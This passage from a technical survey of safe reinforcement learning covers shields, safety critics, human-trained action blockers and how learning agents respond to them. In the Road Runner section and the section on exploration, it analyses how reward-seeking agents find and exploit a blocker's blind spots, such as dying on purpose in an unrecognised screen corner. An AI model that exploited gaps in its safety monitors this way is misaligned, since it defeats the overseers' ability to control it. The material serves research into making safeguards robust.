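On four simulated robots, the method earned high rewards with few violations. It performed about as well as an earlier method that uses a learned model of the environment, and much better than two methods that do not. But Zhang and Guo ran each method only three times per robot. Because their method did not replace any actions, the results also do not show whether its warnings would come early enough to prevent a fall.

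### Shields computed from a model

A computed shield needs a model that lists every state, every action and the probability of each outcome. The shields of Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use the highest probability of staying safe for the next h steps after an action:

P_h(s, a) = sum over all s′ of T(s, a, s′) × P_{h−1}(s′)

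T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. P_{h−1}(s′) is the probability of staying safe for the remaining steps if the agent always takes the safest action from there, and it is 0 if s′ is already unsafe. The shield permits an action if P_h(s, a) is at least 1 − θ, where θ is the accepted risk. Because the calculation assumes the safest later actions, running towards an edge does not count as dangerous merely because the agent might choose worse actions afterwards.

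For the lava jump, P₁ and P₂ are 1 because the agent is still in the air after two steps. P₃ is 0, so a shield with h = 3 blocks the jump at the edge. Brorholt and colleagues measured the effect of h with θ set to 5 per cent. In their crossroads task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding road with a delayed risk, then follows it for 100 steps. In the gravity task, the agent must visit checkpoints near a gravity well without being pulled in. The table shows results for the final policies, averaged over 100 repetitions.

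| Steps of lookahead (h) | Crossroads: unsafe runs | Crossroads: reward | Gravity: unsafe runs | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 9.57 | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 5.12 | 1.5% | 1.24 |

In the crossroads task, looking 75 steps ahead was no better than looking 6. In the gravity task, each extension of the lookahead made the agent safer but reduced its reward.

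The calculation covers one decision at a time and ignores risks the agent has already taken. A shield with θ = 5 per cent permits an action with a 1 per cent risk if the agent can stay safe afterwards. It will permit the same risk again at the next opportunity, so small risks can add up over a run. If the agent reaches a state where no action meets the limit, the shield allows the safest action and any others almost as safe.

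The result also holds only for the model. Suppose someone tries an action 50 times and sees two falls. A model built from these trials gives a risk of 4 per cent, so a shield with a 5 per cent limit permits the action. But if the true risk were 10 per cent, there would be about an 11 per cent chance of seeing two falls or fewer. The shield would then permit an action with twice the allowed risk, even though it enforces the limit correctly according to the model.

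### Learning the model from data

Brorholt and colleagues assume that the designers know which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Their program counts the agent's transitions during training, estimates a range for each probability, and recalculates the shield every 1,000 episodes. If an action's estimated risk is between 10 and 30 per cent and the limit is 20 per cent, a robust shield uses the upper figure and blocks the action, while an optimistic shield uses the lower figure and permits it.

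A robust shield can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show an action to be safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent choose a random action on 5 per cent of steps, without consulting the shield. This helped the agent find better routes in some tasks, but it means the shield can't guarantee safety during training. In most of the five tasks, the number of violations was about the same as with a shield that used the true probabilities. In a task about avoiding another aircraft, however, the final policy was unsafe in 8.3 per cent of runs despite the shield's 5 per cent limit, and the shield often found no action that met this limit.

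Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, get a stronger guarantee by collecting the data first, from earlier runs or a simulator. They learn a set of possible models that contains the true one with a chosen level of confidence. The shield then limits the risk over the whole run under the worst model in the set.

The shield keeps a risk budget. Suppose 5 per cent remains, and an action leads to either a quiet road or a busy one, each with a probability between 40 and 60 per cent. The shield could allow a further risk of 2 per cent on the quiet road and 7 per cent on the busy one. In the worst case, the agent reaches the busy road 60 per cent of the time, and the expected risk is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 7 = 5 per cent. Allowing 8 per cent on the busy road would exceed the budget. Repeated small risks use up the budget, so they can't accumulate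 unnoticed.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield keeps the true risk within the limit, with the chosen confidence, during and after learning. It also permits every policy that is safe under all the models in the set, so it is no stricter than necessary given the data. In their experiments, shields built from a single estimate of each probability sometimes let the risk exceed the limit. The proof assumes that the program can describe the safety-relevant part of the environment with a finite number of states, and that the environment behaves as it did when the data were collected.

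### Data, guarantees and scale

| Method | Data needed | Guarantee | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety critic | Recorded failures, from the agent's own training or a prepared dataset | A limit on the probability of failure, under strong assumptions | Simulated robots, camera images and one real robot |
| Imagined futures | Labels for immediate harm, plus enough experience to predict what happens next | None | Five simulated movement tasks |
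| Labels for whole runs | Many runs, including failed ones | None for the number of violations | Four simulated robots |
| Computed shield | A full model, or the possible transitions plus data on their probabilities | A risk limit for the model, or for the real environment with a stated confidence | 202 to 2,000 states in the work of Brorholt and colleagues |

Shields give the strongest guarantees, but they need a manageable list of states. A safety critic can work directly from camera images, where no such list exists, but its guarantee holds only if its scores reach a level of accuracy that a neural network is not certain to achieve.

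The methods also differ in whether they need examples of failure, such as the agent falling into the lava. A safety critic and a classifier of whole runs both do. A designer who knows where the lava is can build a shield without any. A method that imagines futures could, in principle, need very few. Its models could learn how jumps work on solid ground, and its blockers could learn from a person who stops the agent just before it touches the lava, at a place where it can still step back. Xu and colleagues did not test this, and let their agents hit obstacles in simulation.

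## What follows a block, and how the learning agent reacts

When a blocker or a safety critic stops an action, something else has to happen in its place. A human overseer can choose a different response each time, such as braking for a pedestrian or steering around a fallen branch. Saunders and colleagues could have trained their blocker to copy these choices also, but that is harder to learn than whether to block, so they used simple rules instead.

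### Choosing what happens instead

The simplest rule is a fixed replacement. In Pong, the program replaced every blocked action with "up", which moves the paddle away from the forbidden strip. In Space Invaders, it kept the agent's movement and removed only the shot. A person could also write a table with a different fallback action for each kind of situation. Either way, someone has to know in advance which action will be safe wherever a block might occur. Braking, for example, is a good fallback at a pedestrian crossing but a bad one on a railway line.

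*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) points out that when a fixed fallback action replaces blocked actions, the agent tries the fallback far more often than the other safe actions. Picking a random safe action avoids this, but the program then has to identify several safe actions in each state.

Another option is for the program to go down the agent's own ranking of actions and carry out the first one that the blocker allows. This interferes least with what the agent was trying to do. When actions are continuous, like steering angles, the program can't try them one by one, so it can instead pick the safe action closest to the proposed one.

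In Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues paused the game whenever the blocker stopped an action. The agent received a penalty and chose again until it picked an action the blocker allowed. The blocker always allowed the action with the lowest danger score, even if every action was dangerous, so that the agent always had a move. This method relies on pausing the environment between choices, which isn't possible with a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour.

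Both the next-best rule and the request to choose again give the classifier extra chances to make a mistake. Suppose that five of the six available actions are hazards, that the agent ranks the safe one last, and that the blocker misses each hazard with a probability of 2 per cent, independently of the others. The chance that a hazard gets through is then

1 − 0.98⁵ = 9.6 per cent

With a safe fixed replacement, it would be 2 per cent, because the program consults the classifier only once.

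Finally, the program can leave the agent where it is or end the run. An agent that stays in the same state may propose the same blocked action again and get stuck. Ending the run can give the agent a reason to propose dangerous actions. In the Cliff Walking task, the agent loses 1 point per step, and the shortest safe route takes 13 steps. If a block ended the run with no extra penalty, the agent could finish with −1 instead of −13 by trying to step off the cliff on its first move. An extra penalty of more than 12 points would remove this incentive.

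Krasowski and colleagues compared three approaches on a simulated pendulum and quadrotor: replacing unsafe actions, moving them to the nearest safe action, and letting the agent choose only from safe actions. Replacement performed best on average across five learning algorithms and was the easiest to build. All three approaches were completely safe because the program verified each action against a model of the system. A learned blocker lacks this verification, so the result is only a rough guide to which approach would suit it.

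### Which action gets the credit

After a block, the agent can learn from the action it proposed, the one the program carried out, or both. Krasowski and colleagues describe four ways to record what happened. To compare them in Cliff Walking, suppose the agent is on the starting square with all its estimates at 0 and proposes "right", which leads off the cliff. The blocker substitutes "up", and the agent receives a reward of -1. As before, each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards the observed value.

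| What the program records | New estimate for "right" | New estimate for "up" |
|---|---|---|
| The blocked action, with the reward for the fallback | −0.1 | 0 |
| The blocked action, with a penalty of 100 | −10 | 0 |
| The fallback, with its own reward | 0 | −0.1 |
| The blocked action with the penalty, and the fallback with its own reward | −10 | −0.1 |

With the first method, the agent learns that walking off the cliff brings no larger penalty than an ordinary step, which is true only while the blocker is there. The third method gives an estimate for "up" that is accurate with or without a blocker. But the estimate for "right" never changes, so the agent may go on proposing "right" indefinitely.

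The fourth method avoids both problems. It updates the estimate for "up" with the reward and the new state, because moving up produced them. It applies the penalty to the estimate for the action the agent should stop proposing.

Training on the replacement action works well for algorithms such as Q-learning, which can learn from actions the agent did not choose. On-policy algorithms are designed to learn from actions chosen by the agent's current policy. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that these may learn better from the action the agent proposed. In their experiments, adding a penalty whenever the safety check intervened improved training.

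### Learning in a changed environment

An agent with a blocker learns in a different environment from the one without it. In Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, φ(s, a) stands for the action carried out when the agent proposes a in state s. The agent then experiences these transition probabilities and rewards:

P_φ(s′ | s, a) = P(s′ | s, φ(s, a))

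r_φ(s, a) = r(s, φ(s, a))

Here P and r describe the original environment. Oh and colleagues prove that this change need not make the agent worse at its task in the long run. The proof requires a perfect safety filter, which intervenes only when an action could lead to a state where the agent can't be certain of staying safe forever.

The filter turns whatever the agent proposes into safe behaviour, so the agent can't do better than the best safe policy. It also leaves safe actions alone, so the agent can follow that policy without interference. The best result with the filter is therefore the same as the best safe result without it, and a learning algorithm that would normally find the best policy will still find it.

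Either part of the theorem can fail with a learned blocker. A miss lets through unsafe behaviour, and a false block may rule out an action that the best policy needs. The theorem also assumes that the filter never changes, but a team may retrain its blocker or move the threshold partway through training.

Blocking seems to do little harm to learning and may help. Oh and colleagues saw no safety violations in a set of simulated tasks, and their agents eventually performed at least as well as unfiltered ones. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) cites earlier studies in which filtered agents needed less experience to learn because they explored only safe states. Saunders and colleagues found that blocked agents improved faster and earned more reward than agents that were only penalised.

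The agent can, however, become dependent on the filter. The theorem covers an agent that keeps its filter after training. Without a penalty, a policy that proposes a dangerous action at every step can count as optimal, as long as the filter always replaces it with the right one. Oh and colleagues mention earlier work in which controllers that ignored their filter kept triggering it and moved back and forth instead of making progress.

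Different blocked actions can lead to the same result for the agent. Suppose the sharpest safe steering angle is 10 degrees, and the program replaces anything sharper with 10. The agent gets the same result whether it proposes 15 degrees or 40, so it has no evidence that 15 is closer to being safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant et al., 2025) calls this action aliasing. With a fixed fallback action, every blocked proposal in a given state leads to the same result.

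A common remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction:

w × (proposed action − action carried out)²

With w = 1, the agent loses 25 points for proposing 15 degrees and 900 for proposing 40, so it can learn which way to adjust. Markgraf and colleagues tested such penalties on four simulated tasks. With one of their two algorithms, the penalties clearly helped the agent balance a pendulum and a quadrotor. They slightly hurt its performance in a navigation task, where the best route passes close to obstacles. Large values of w could also make learning much worse on the pendulum.

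Markgraf and colleagues computed their safeguards from models. A learned blocker would penalise some safe actions by mistake, and the agent would learn to avoid those too.

### Blocking against punishing

A penalty on its own has a harder job than a penalty combined with a block. Let the penalty be p, let γ be the discount on future rewards, and let V(s′) be the value of the state that the fallback action a* leads to. The agent can propose a hazard and be blocked, or propose a* itself:

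- Proposing the hazard is worth −p + γ × V(s′).
- Proposing a* is worth R(s, a*) + γ × V(s′).

A blocked action and a* lead to the same state, so the agent should prefer a* as long as −p is lower than R(s, a*). Even a small penalty can be enough. Without the block, a dangerous action leads to a different state and may earn its own reward, so the penalty has to outweigh everything the agent could gain from the catastrophe.

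In the Atari experiments, the penalty exceeded the best total score by 46 points in Pong and by 15,000 in Road Runner. In Space Invaders, the learning algorithm reduced every reward to +1 or −1, so a penalty could not outweigh the rewards of a whole game.

The penalised agents began training with a person who blocked every catastrophe, and afterwards received only penalties. In Pong, they never stopped causing catastrophes. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues counted how often an agent with a blocker still tried to enter the forbidden strip. A penalised agent would enter it about as often, since nothing would block its attempts.

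They suspected two causes. The agent normally picks its actions at random, according to probabilities set by its network, so it could enter the strip by bad luck. Continued training could also be making the network worse. They tested the first explanation by making the agent always take its most probable action, and the second by switching learning off.

| How the agent picks actions | Learning | Attempted catastrophes per episode | Standard error |
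|---|---|---|---|
| At random, by its probabilities | On | 0.012 | 0.004 |
| Always the most probable action | On | 0.079 | 0.017 |
| At random, by its probabilities | Off | 0.003 | 0.001 |
| Always the most probable action | Off | 0 | 0 |

While the agent was still learning, it tried to enter the strip about once in 83 episodes, and removing the randomness from its choices did not lower the rate. With learning turned off, the rate fell to once in 333 episodes, and to zero when the agent also stopped choosing at random. The two rates with random choices differ by only about two standard errors, so the comparison without randomness is stronger evidence that learning itself is the main cause.

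Saunders and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it once learned because it keeps training on other things. (The word "catastrophic" here refers to the loss of knowledge, not to the accidents.) In Pong, it would work like this:

1. The agent enters the strip, receives a large penalty and learns to stay away.
2. Its new experience then contains almost no examples of the strip.
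3. Each update changes weights that the network uses for many situations at once, including those near the strip.
4. Nothing corrects the resulting errors until the agent enters the strip again.

The Pong agent updated its network after every 20 steps. If it attempted a dangerous action once in 100,000 frames, only about one update in 5,000 would include an example of the danger. A table of values wouldn't lose what it had learned about the danger between those updates, because changing one entry leaves the others as they were.

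A blocker doesn't forget in this way either, because its training stops before it takes over. The agent still forgets and may try a dangerous action again, but if the blocker catches the attempt, the agent only receives a penalty. An agent trained with penalties but no blocker has to cause another catastrophe to be reminded of the danger.

### Intrinsic fear

A danger classifier can also help an agent remember without blocking anything. Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016), in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, train a classifier F to estimate the chance that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, which they call the fear radius. They subtract its output from the value that Q-learning aims for:

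y = r + max Q(s′, a′) − λ × F(s′)

Here r is the reward, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in the next state s′, and λ sets the strength of the fear. After each catastrophe, the program adds the states just before it to a permanent store of dangerous states. The classifier trains on equal numbers of dangerous and safe states, so its training data always includes dangerous ones, however rarely the agent meets them.

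Lipton and colleagues first tested this on a simple game in which a player walks along a hill and earns more reward the higher it stands. There is a cliff just past the top. An ordinary agent learned to stop in time, but with further training it went back to walking uphill everywhere and fell off. Agents with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. Showing the ordinary agent its past catastrophes more often did not help.

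The fear radius has to be long enough for the agent to react. When an agent balanced a pole on a moving cart, a short radius sometimes produced a classifier that warned only in the last five moves, too late to keep the pole from falling. Lipton and colleagues used a radius of 20 steps instead. A blocker has the same difficulty with dangers it must recognise several steps ahead.

They also tested the method on three Atari games, counting every lost life as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, the agent earned more reward and lost fewer lives than an ordinary agent. In Seaquest, it earned more but lost lives about as often. They suggest the agent may have been accepting deaths in return for a higher score. A blocker is meant to prevent this trade, which a penalty leaves the agent free to make.

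Lipton and colleagues also give a limit on how much reward the agent can lose because of the fear penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the best policy spends at most a share ε of its time in danger states, the average loss per step is at most λ × ε. With λ = 0.5, as in the Atari games, and ε = 0.02, the limit is 0.01. With λ = 40, as on the hill, it would be 0.8, which is too loose to rule out much. The loss is higher if the classifier raises false alarms in places the best policy has to visit.

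Intrinsic fear doesn't prevent every catastrophe, because its classifier needs catastrophes to learn from. It is better suited to stopping an agent from repeating its mistakes.

### Taking the safeguard away

An agent that learns the safety rule from being blocked might eventually manage without the blocker. Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* with a simulated point that had to reach a goal without crossing a circular danger zone. When the agent chose an unsafe action during training, some versions of the program replaced it with the agent's best safe alternative, and others left the agent where it was. Some versions taught the agent directly that unsafe actions lead to failure, with or without one of these interventions.

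The researchers then switched off all interventions and tested 5,000 runs for each method and setting. Almost all versions of their method, which learns from both failed and successful attempts, reached the goal and stayed out of the centre of the danger zone. Two older methods that learn only from what an agent has achieved were less accurate. They avoided the centre better when trained with safe alternatives, but did worse when the program had held the agent in place.

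An agent can learn a safety rule well enough to follow it without help, at least when the rule is defined by a fixed circle that the program checks exactly. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to guarantee this.

In Pong, too, attempts at dangerous actions fell to zero once the agent stopped learning and choosing actions at random. Removing the blocker while an agent is still learning is riskier, because the agent can then forget to avoid those actions.

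### The Road Runner failure

Saunders and colleagues found in Road Runner that a blocker can fail even if it stays in place throughout training. The player earns points by eating birdseed and knocking out the coyote, and loses a life if the coyote catches it. On the first level, the player only has to keep running to avoid the coyote.

However, the agent could raise its score by dying at the right moment. It then repeated part of the first level, where it could score more points than on the unfamiliar second level, which would have taken a long time to learn to play well. Other researchers had already seen agents learn to die on purpose for this reason. Saunders and colleagues wanted their blocker to prevent this by stopping every death on the first level.

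With the blocker in place, the death rate was very low early in training, apart from a few brief spikes. After 16 million frames, it rose until it was nearly as high as with no oversight. Videos showed that the blocker was still stopping the usual way of dying, but the agent had found another way, which was to run along the very top of the screen to the top right corner and wait there for the coyote. The early spikes came when the blocker failed in other ways.

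Saunders and colleagues presume that the classifier did not recognise the danger because the player looks different at the top of the screen. In preliminary experiments, the agent had found different weaknesses in an even earlier blocker.

Correcting labels among the blocker's 20,000 training frames took 20 minutes, and retraining it on the corrected labels cut deaths from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

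The repair does not show exactly what had gone wrong, because the researchers corrected old labels and did not report adding examples from the corner of the screen. The corrections may have taught the classifier about that corner or made it more reliable in general. Even the better blocker would allow about 1,600 deaths in 16 million frames.

### How reward turns exploration into a search for errors

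An agent can find a blocker's weaknesses without knowing that the blocker exists. When the blocker catches a dangerous action, the agent receives a penalty and becomes less likely to try that action again. When the blocker misses one, the agent receives no penalty and keeps whatever reward the action earned, so it becomes more likely to repeat the action if that reward was higher than the reward for safe play.

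Suppose an untrained agent proposes 1,000 hazardous actions, of which the classifier blocks 990 and misses 10, a miss rate of 1 per cent. After some training, the agent proposes the recognised hazards a hundred times less often and the missed ones twice as often. The classifier now blocks about 10 hazardous actions and misses 20, so its miss rate is about 67 per cent. The rate has risen, even though the classifier hasn't changed, because most of the hazardous actions the agent now proposes are ones the classifier doesn't recognise.

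This makes the distribution shift that a learning agent causes particularly harmful. The agent's reward selects for images that the classifier gets wrong, whereas moving a robot to a new house produces unfamiliar images without selecting for errors. Neither a test on early labels nor a conformal threshold accounts for this selection.

This kind of failure is more likely when the catastrophe earns the agent reward, as dying did in Road Runner, and when the blocker makes the same mistake every time. Markgraf and colleagues also tracked how often their safeguard intervened while the agent was learning. Their safeguard calculated which actions were safe, so there were no missed hazards for the agent to find as long as the safeguard's model was right.

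### Keeping up with the agent

Saunders and colleagues suggest repeated oversight phases, in which a person returns to label new examples as the agent's behaviour changes. In Road Runner, this would probably have exposed the problem. If an overseer had returned after every million frames and labelled another 20,000 at the pace of the Pong overseers, the 16 visits would have taken about 71 hours in total. Once the agent had learned to die in the corner, each visit would have included about 40 attempts, more than enough for a person to notice. But the agent could have died almost 2,000 times between visits. More frequent visits would reduce the number of deaths but take more of the overseer's time.

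Retraining the blocker on the labels from each visit closes the gaps the agent has already found, but it also changes the environment again. The route to the corner no longer earns reward, so the agent goes back to exploring and may find another gap. The Road Runner blocker improved from one version to the next but never eliminated deaths, and further rounds might not have done so either.

Penalising the agent for blocked attempts makes it propose fewer dangerous actions, which helps if the blocker's misses are random. It doesn't help with a hazard that the blocker never recognises. The Road Runner agent already received a penalty for each blocked action. The penalty applied to attempts at the usual way of dying but not to dying in the corner, so it may even have made the corner relatively more attractive.

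Penalising missed catastrophes as well might work better. A program can easily detect a lost life afterwards, even if the blocker failed to predict it. The program could then take away the points that the agent gained by dying and, as intrinsic fear does, store the preceding frames as new examples of danger. This combination would remove the reward for finding a gap in the blocker, but discovering each new gap would still take at least one death. The Road Runner experiments do not include this combination.

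## Moving a blocker to a new environment

Labeling data takes a lot of work, so a team with a working blocker will want to reuse it. Whether it will still work in a new environment depends on how the environments differ. The move can alter how often each state-action pair occurs, introduce pairs that were absent from the blocker's training data, or make previously safe pairs dangerous.

For the robot vacuum with a blocker that guards the stairs, four kinds of change might look like this:

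| What is new | Example | What it means for the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | Different navigation software in the same house | The same pairs in a different mix |
| The layout | Another house with stairs | New images, but the same rule |
| The task | Carrying laundry between rooms instead of cleaning | The same rule, applied in places the vacuum seldom visited |
| The danger | The owner also wants it to avoid the cat's water bowl | Some pairs that were safe are now hazards |

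When the agent, layout or task changes, the old labels are still correct, and the difficulty is how far the classifier can generalize from them. A new danger makes some of the labels wrong. A human overseer could handle the water bowl after hearing one sentence about it, but would have to start watching again in each new house.

Real moves can combine these changes. A change in physics can also make old labels wrong without adding a new danger. On a freshly polished floor, the vacuum needs longer to stop, so an action near the stairs that used to be safe may now end in a fall.

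### A new agent

Saunders and colleagues tested a change of agent in Pong. Their blocker had learned from a person overseeing an agent that used A3C, an algorithm that directly adjusts the probability of each action. They then used the same blocker to guard other agents:

- A3C agents with different network designs and settings
- an agent that used Double DQN, a form of Q-learning with a neural network
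- an A3C agent that had previously trained on an altered version of Pong, which rewarded it for entering the forbidden strip

The blocker stopped every catastrophe, and all the agents still mastered the game.

The blocker needs no access to the agent's inner workings, so it can work with a new agent as long as that agent chooses from the same list of actions. It receives its own colour frames of the game, while the original A3C agent received smaller greyscale ones. Pong also made the transfer easier, because whether a move is hazardous depends almost entirely on the paddle's height and the direction of the move, and a paddle near the strip looks much the same whichever agent controls it.

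The agent that had learned to seek the strip tested the blocker by trying to enter unusually often. However, it had been rewarded for entering the strip only during its earlier training. An agent that is still rewarded for getting past the blocker is harder to guard against, as the Road Runner failure showed.

A more skilful agent can also reach places that the labelled agent never saw, such as the second level of Road Runner.

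### A new layout with the same dangers

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, trained agents on a limited number of layouts and tested them on others. Each layout was a five-by-five grid with one lava and one goal square. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for entering the lava. An episode also ended after 50 steps. Running out of time counted as an acceptable failure, but entering the lava counted as a catastrophe.

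In one version, the agent saw the whole grid. In a harder version, it first saw only a three-by-three block of squares and uncovered the rest as it moved.

The agents used Q-learning with a neural network. They still entered the lava on unseen grids, even after training on 1,000 layouts. Kenton and colleagues therefore added a blocker:

1. While the agent trained, the program stored every state and action, with a label recording whether the action led straight into the lava.
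2. After the agent had finished training, a separate neural network learned to predict these labels.
3. On an unseen grid, the agent proposed the action with the highest estimated value. If the blocker's danger score was above the threshold, the program tried the action with the next highest value.
4. If the blocker rejected every action, the episode ended.

No person labelled the data, but each example of danger came from an agent entering the lava. The method therefore needs a simulator in which accidents do no harm.

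The researchers also tried two changes to the agent itself. One used an ensemble of nine networks, trained separately from different starting points, and averaged their value estimates. The other used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that it relies less on any one part.

In one example, the agent is on an unseen grid where moving left would take it into the lava. The blocker, with a threshold of 0.5, stops that move. One of the nine networks would have moved left on its own, but the average of all nine avoids the lava.

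Across all the unseen grids, the agent with a blocker entered the lava less often than the plain agent, but when trained on more than 100 layouts it also solved fewer grids. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the blocker may have been too cautious, stopping safe moves that the agent needed to reach the goal. If they used the threshold of 0.5 throughout, the network must have given high danger scores to safe moves on unfamiliar grids, since that threshold is not very low.

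Agents trained on 100 or fewer layouts often failed to find the goal even without false blocks, which may be why false blocks reduced success only for agents trained on more layouts. Those agents could solve most grids, so there were more successes for false blocks to prevent.

The number of layouts matters because training for longer on the same grids adds few new examples of danger. A lava square has at most four neighbours, so a fully visible layout contains at most four hazardous pairs, one from each neighbouring square. A hundred layouts therefore give the classifier at most 400 different hazardous pairs, however many times the agent falls in. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier work on similar grids in which 10,000 training layouts were enough for agents to generalise perfectly.

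They then used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent has to reach a coin on the right of the screen. They removed every obstacle except lava and trained five agents on each of four sets of levels, containing 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. They tested ensembles and dropout again, but not a blocker. Ensembles did not clearly reduce catastrophes on unseen levels, apart from a slight improvement with 10 training levels, and dropout did worse than the ordinary agent.

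On the grids, each catastrophe followed directly from the last action. Kenton and colleagues suspect that CoinRun was harder because its catastrophes come several steps after the jump that causes them. This delay would probably have made a plain blocker fail too.

The five agents in an ensemble were still useful as an alarm. Each agent estimated the reward it could expect from the current state, and the program combined the average μ and the standard deviation σ of these estimates into a score:

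U = α × μ + β × σ

The numbers α and β set how much the average and the disagreement count. After training on 10 levels, including the disagreement improved predictions of a catastrophe one step ahead. It helped less for predictions ten steps ahead, or after training on more levels.

Kenton and colleagues propose using such an alarm to call a person. But the alarm works best one step before the agent reaches the lava, when the agent is usually already in the air and it is too late for a person to help.

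These experiments date from 2019 and used small networks trained from scratch. They show that a blocker can learn to recognise a simple danger in unseen layouts, though it also blocks some safe actions. They are weak evidence of how well a modern pretrained vision model would recognise lava in a new place.

### A new task in which old safety lessons apply

A change of task affects a plain blocker less than a safety critic. Driving over the top step is a hazard whether the vacuum is cleaning or carrying laundry. But a safety critic's scores also depend on what the agent does next. A new task changes that behaviour, so the critic's old estimates may be wrong even in familiar states.

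Srinivasan and colleagues designed their critic for this situation. The agent first practises an easier task where failures are tolerable, such as a simulation or a robot moving slowly, and the critic learns from those failures. During practice, the program favours actions that score just below the threshold, because they reveal most about where the boundary between safe and unsafe lies. The agent then learns the new task while the critic rejects actions it scores as too risky. If every candidate scores above the threshold, the program carries out the lowest-scoring one.

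The threshold also has to be chosen during practice, because testing values on the new task could cause the failures the threshold is meant to prevent. With the default threshold of 0.1 and discount of 0.7, the critic can flag an inevitable failure up to six steps ahead, since 0.7⁶ (about 0.12) is above the threshold and 0.7⁷ (about 0.08) is below it.

Two of the simulated tasks show what changed between practice and the new task:

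| Robot | Practice | New task | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged walker | Walk at 0.3 metres per second | Walk at 0.4 metres per second | Falling over |
| Five-fingered hand | Turn a cube by a quarter turn | Turn it by an extra eighth of a turn | Dropping the cube |

While learning to walk faster, the robot with the critic fell in about 5 per cent of episodes. An agent that had the same practice but no critic fell about three times as often. In a two-dimensional navigation task with lava pits, the agent with the critic fell into the lava about 1 per cent of the time.

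The hand dropped the cube less often with the critic than with any other method, but it was worse at turning the cube than an agent without a critic. Srinivasan and colleagues attribute the worse turning to excessive caution. A larger turn may require movements that were rare or usually ended badly during practice, so the critic would score them as dangerous even if a more skilful hand could perform them safely.

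In another version of the walking task, the researchers increased the friction of the robot's feet by 25 per cent, which changed the effects of familiar actions. They report that the method still worked, both with this change and when they randomly varied friction and the masses of the robot's body and legs. A critic trained under several conditions is more likely to work in a new one.

The safety proof for the critic holds only if the practice data cover the new task. Walking a third faster is a modest change, and a robot that often stumbled during practice had probably already moved at many speeds. The experiments do not show whether the critic would help if the robot had to climb stairs. Even on these related tasks, the critic reduced failures but did not eliminate them.

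### A new kind of danger

When the overseer adds a new danger to block, the simplest solution is to train another blocker for it and run both, without retraining the old one. But the number of blockers grows with the number of rules, and each new one needs its own training examples.

Tabbara and colleagues tried to avoid this by giving a single filter the safety rule as a sentence. The filter receives two camera views, the positions of the robot's joints and a rule such as "avoid the wine bottle". A pretrained model from a system that controls robots using images and instructions turns these inputs into 2,048 numbers. The filter's critic then scores the proposed action. If the user changes the rule, the same movement in the same scene can get a different score.

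The critic estimates how close the robot will come to failure if it acts as safely as possible from now on. The score of a state s follows the rule

V(s) = min{h(s), max V(s′)}

Here h(s) is the current safety margin, such as the distance to the bottle minus the smallest allowed distance. The maximum is over the actions available in s, each leading to a next state s′. If the robot's best path has margins of 10, 4 and 7 centimetres, its score is 4. A negative score means the robot can't avoid a failure. During training, Tabbara and colleagues also discount later margins.

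If a proposed action scores too low, the program samples several alternatives, some close to that action and some from a policy trained to stay safe. It then carries out the passing alternative closest to the proposed action.

#### New colours and shapes

In one experiment, a simulated arm had to stack coloured blocks in a given order. The rule named the next block, for example "grasp the red cube", and grasping the wrong one counted as a violation. The controller always reached for the nearest block, and the researchers arranged the blocks so that the nearest one was never correct at the start. Without the filter, the arm never followed the order.

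With camera images and familiar colours, the filter kept the order in 80 per cent of trials with three blocks and 64 per cent with four. The researchers then replaced two of the colours with yellow and purple, which were not used in training. This made no real difference with three blocks, where the success rate was 82 per cent, but with four blocks the rate fell to 44 per cent.

The trials with familiar colours used 50 scenes. If the others did too, the fall from 64 to 44 per cent is about two standard errors, which suggests a real decline but leaves its size uncertain. Keeping the order was also easier than completing the task. The arm never completed a stack of four, even with familiar colours.

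The filter handled new shapes less well than new colours. When cylinders in unseen colours replaced two of the three cubes, it kept the order in 72 per cent of trials. With one cylinder and one cube of the same colour, so only shape identified the target, it succeeded in 62 per cent. When the rule mentioned a cube but the object was a cylinder, it chose the right colour 64 per cent of the time. Tabbara and colleagues conclude that the filter uses both colour and shape. They also note that somebody has to decide whether a filter should refuse a rule that doesn't match the scene or apply it to the closest match.

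#### New objects to avoid

For the rules about avoiding objects, the researchers placed two objects in each scene and named only one of them in the rule. They steered the arm towards the named object in one run and towards the other in a second. A good filter would prevent contact with the named object and allow contact with the other.

| Task | Objects | Hit the object to avoid | Touched the harmless object | Difference |
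|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grabbing a block | Familiar | 26% | 74% | 48 points |
| Grabbing a block | New | 52% | 60% | 8 points |
| Wiping a table | Familiar | 38% | 56% | 18 points |
| Wiping a table | New | 56% | 70% | 14 points |

With new objects, collisions rose in both tasks, apparently for different reasons. In the grabbing task, the filter almost stopped distinguishing between the object in the rule and the harmless one. In the wiping task, it distinguished between them about as well as before but intervened less often overall. A stricter threshold might have compensated for this in the wiping task, but it would have helped little in the grabbing task because it would have stopped nearly as many harmless contacts as collisions.

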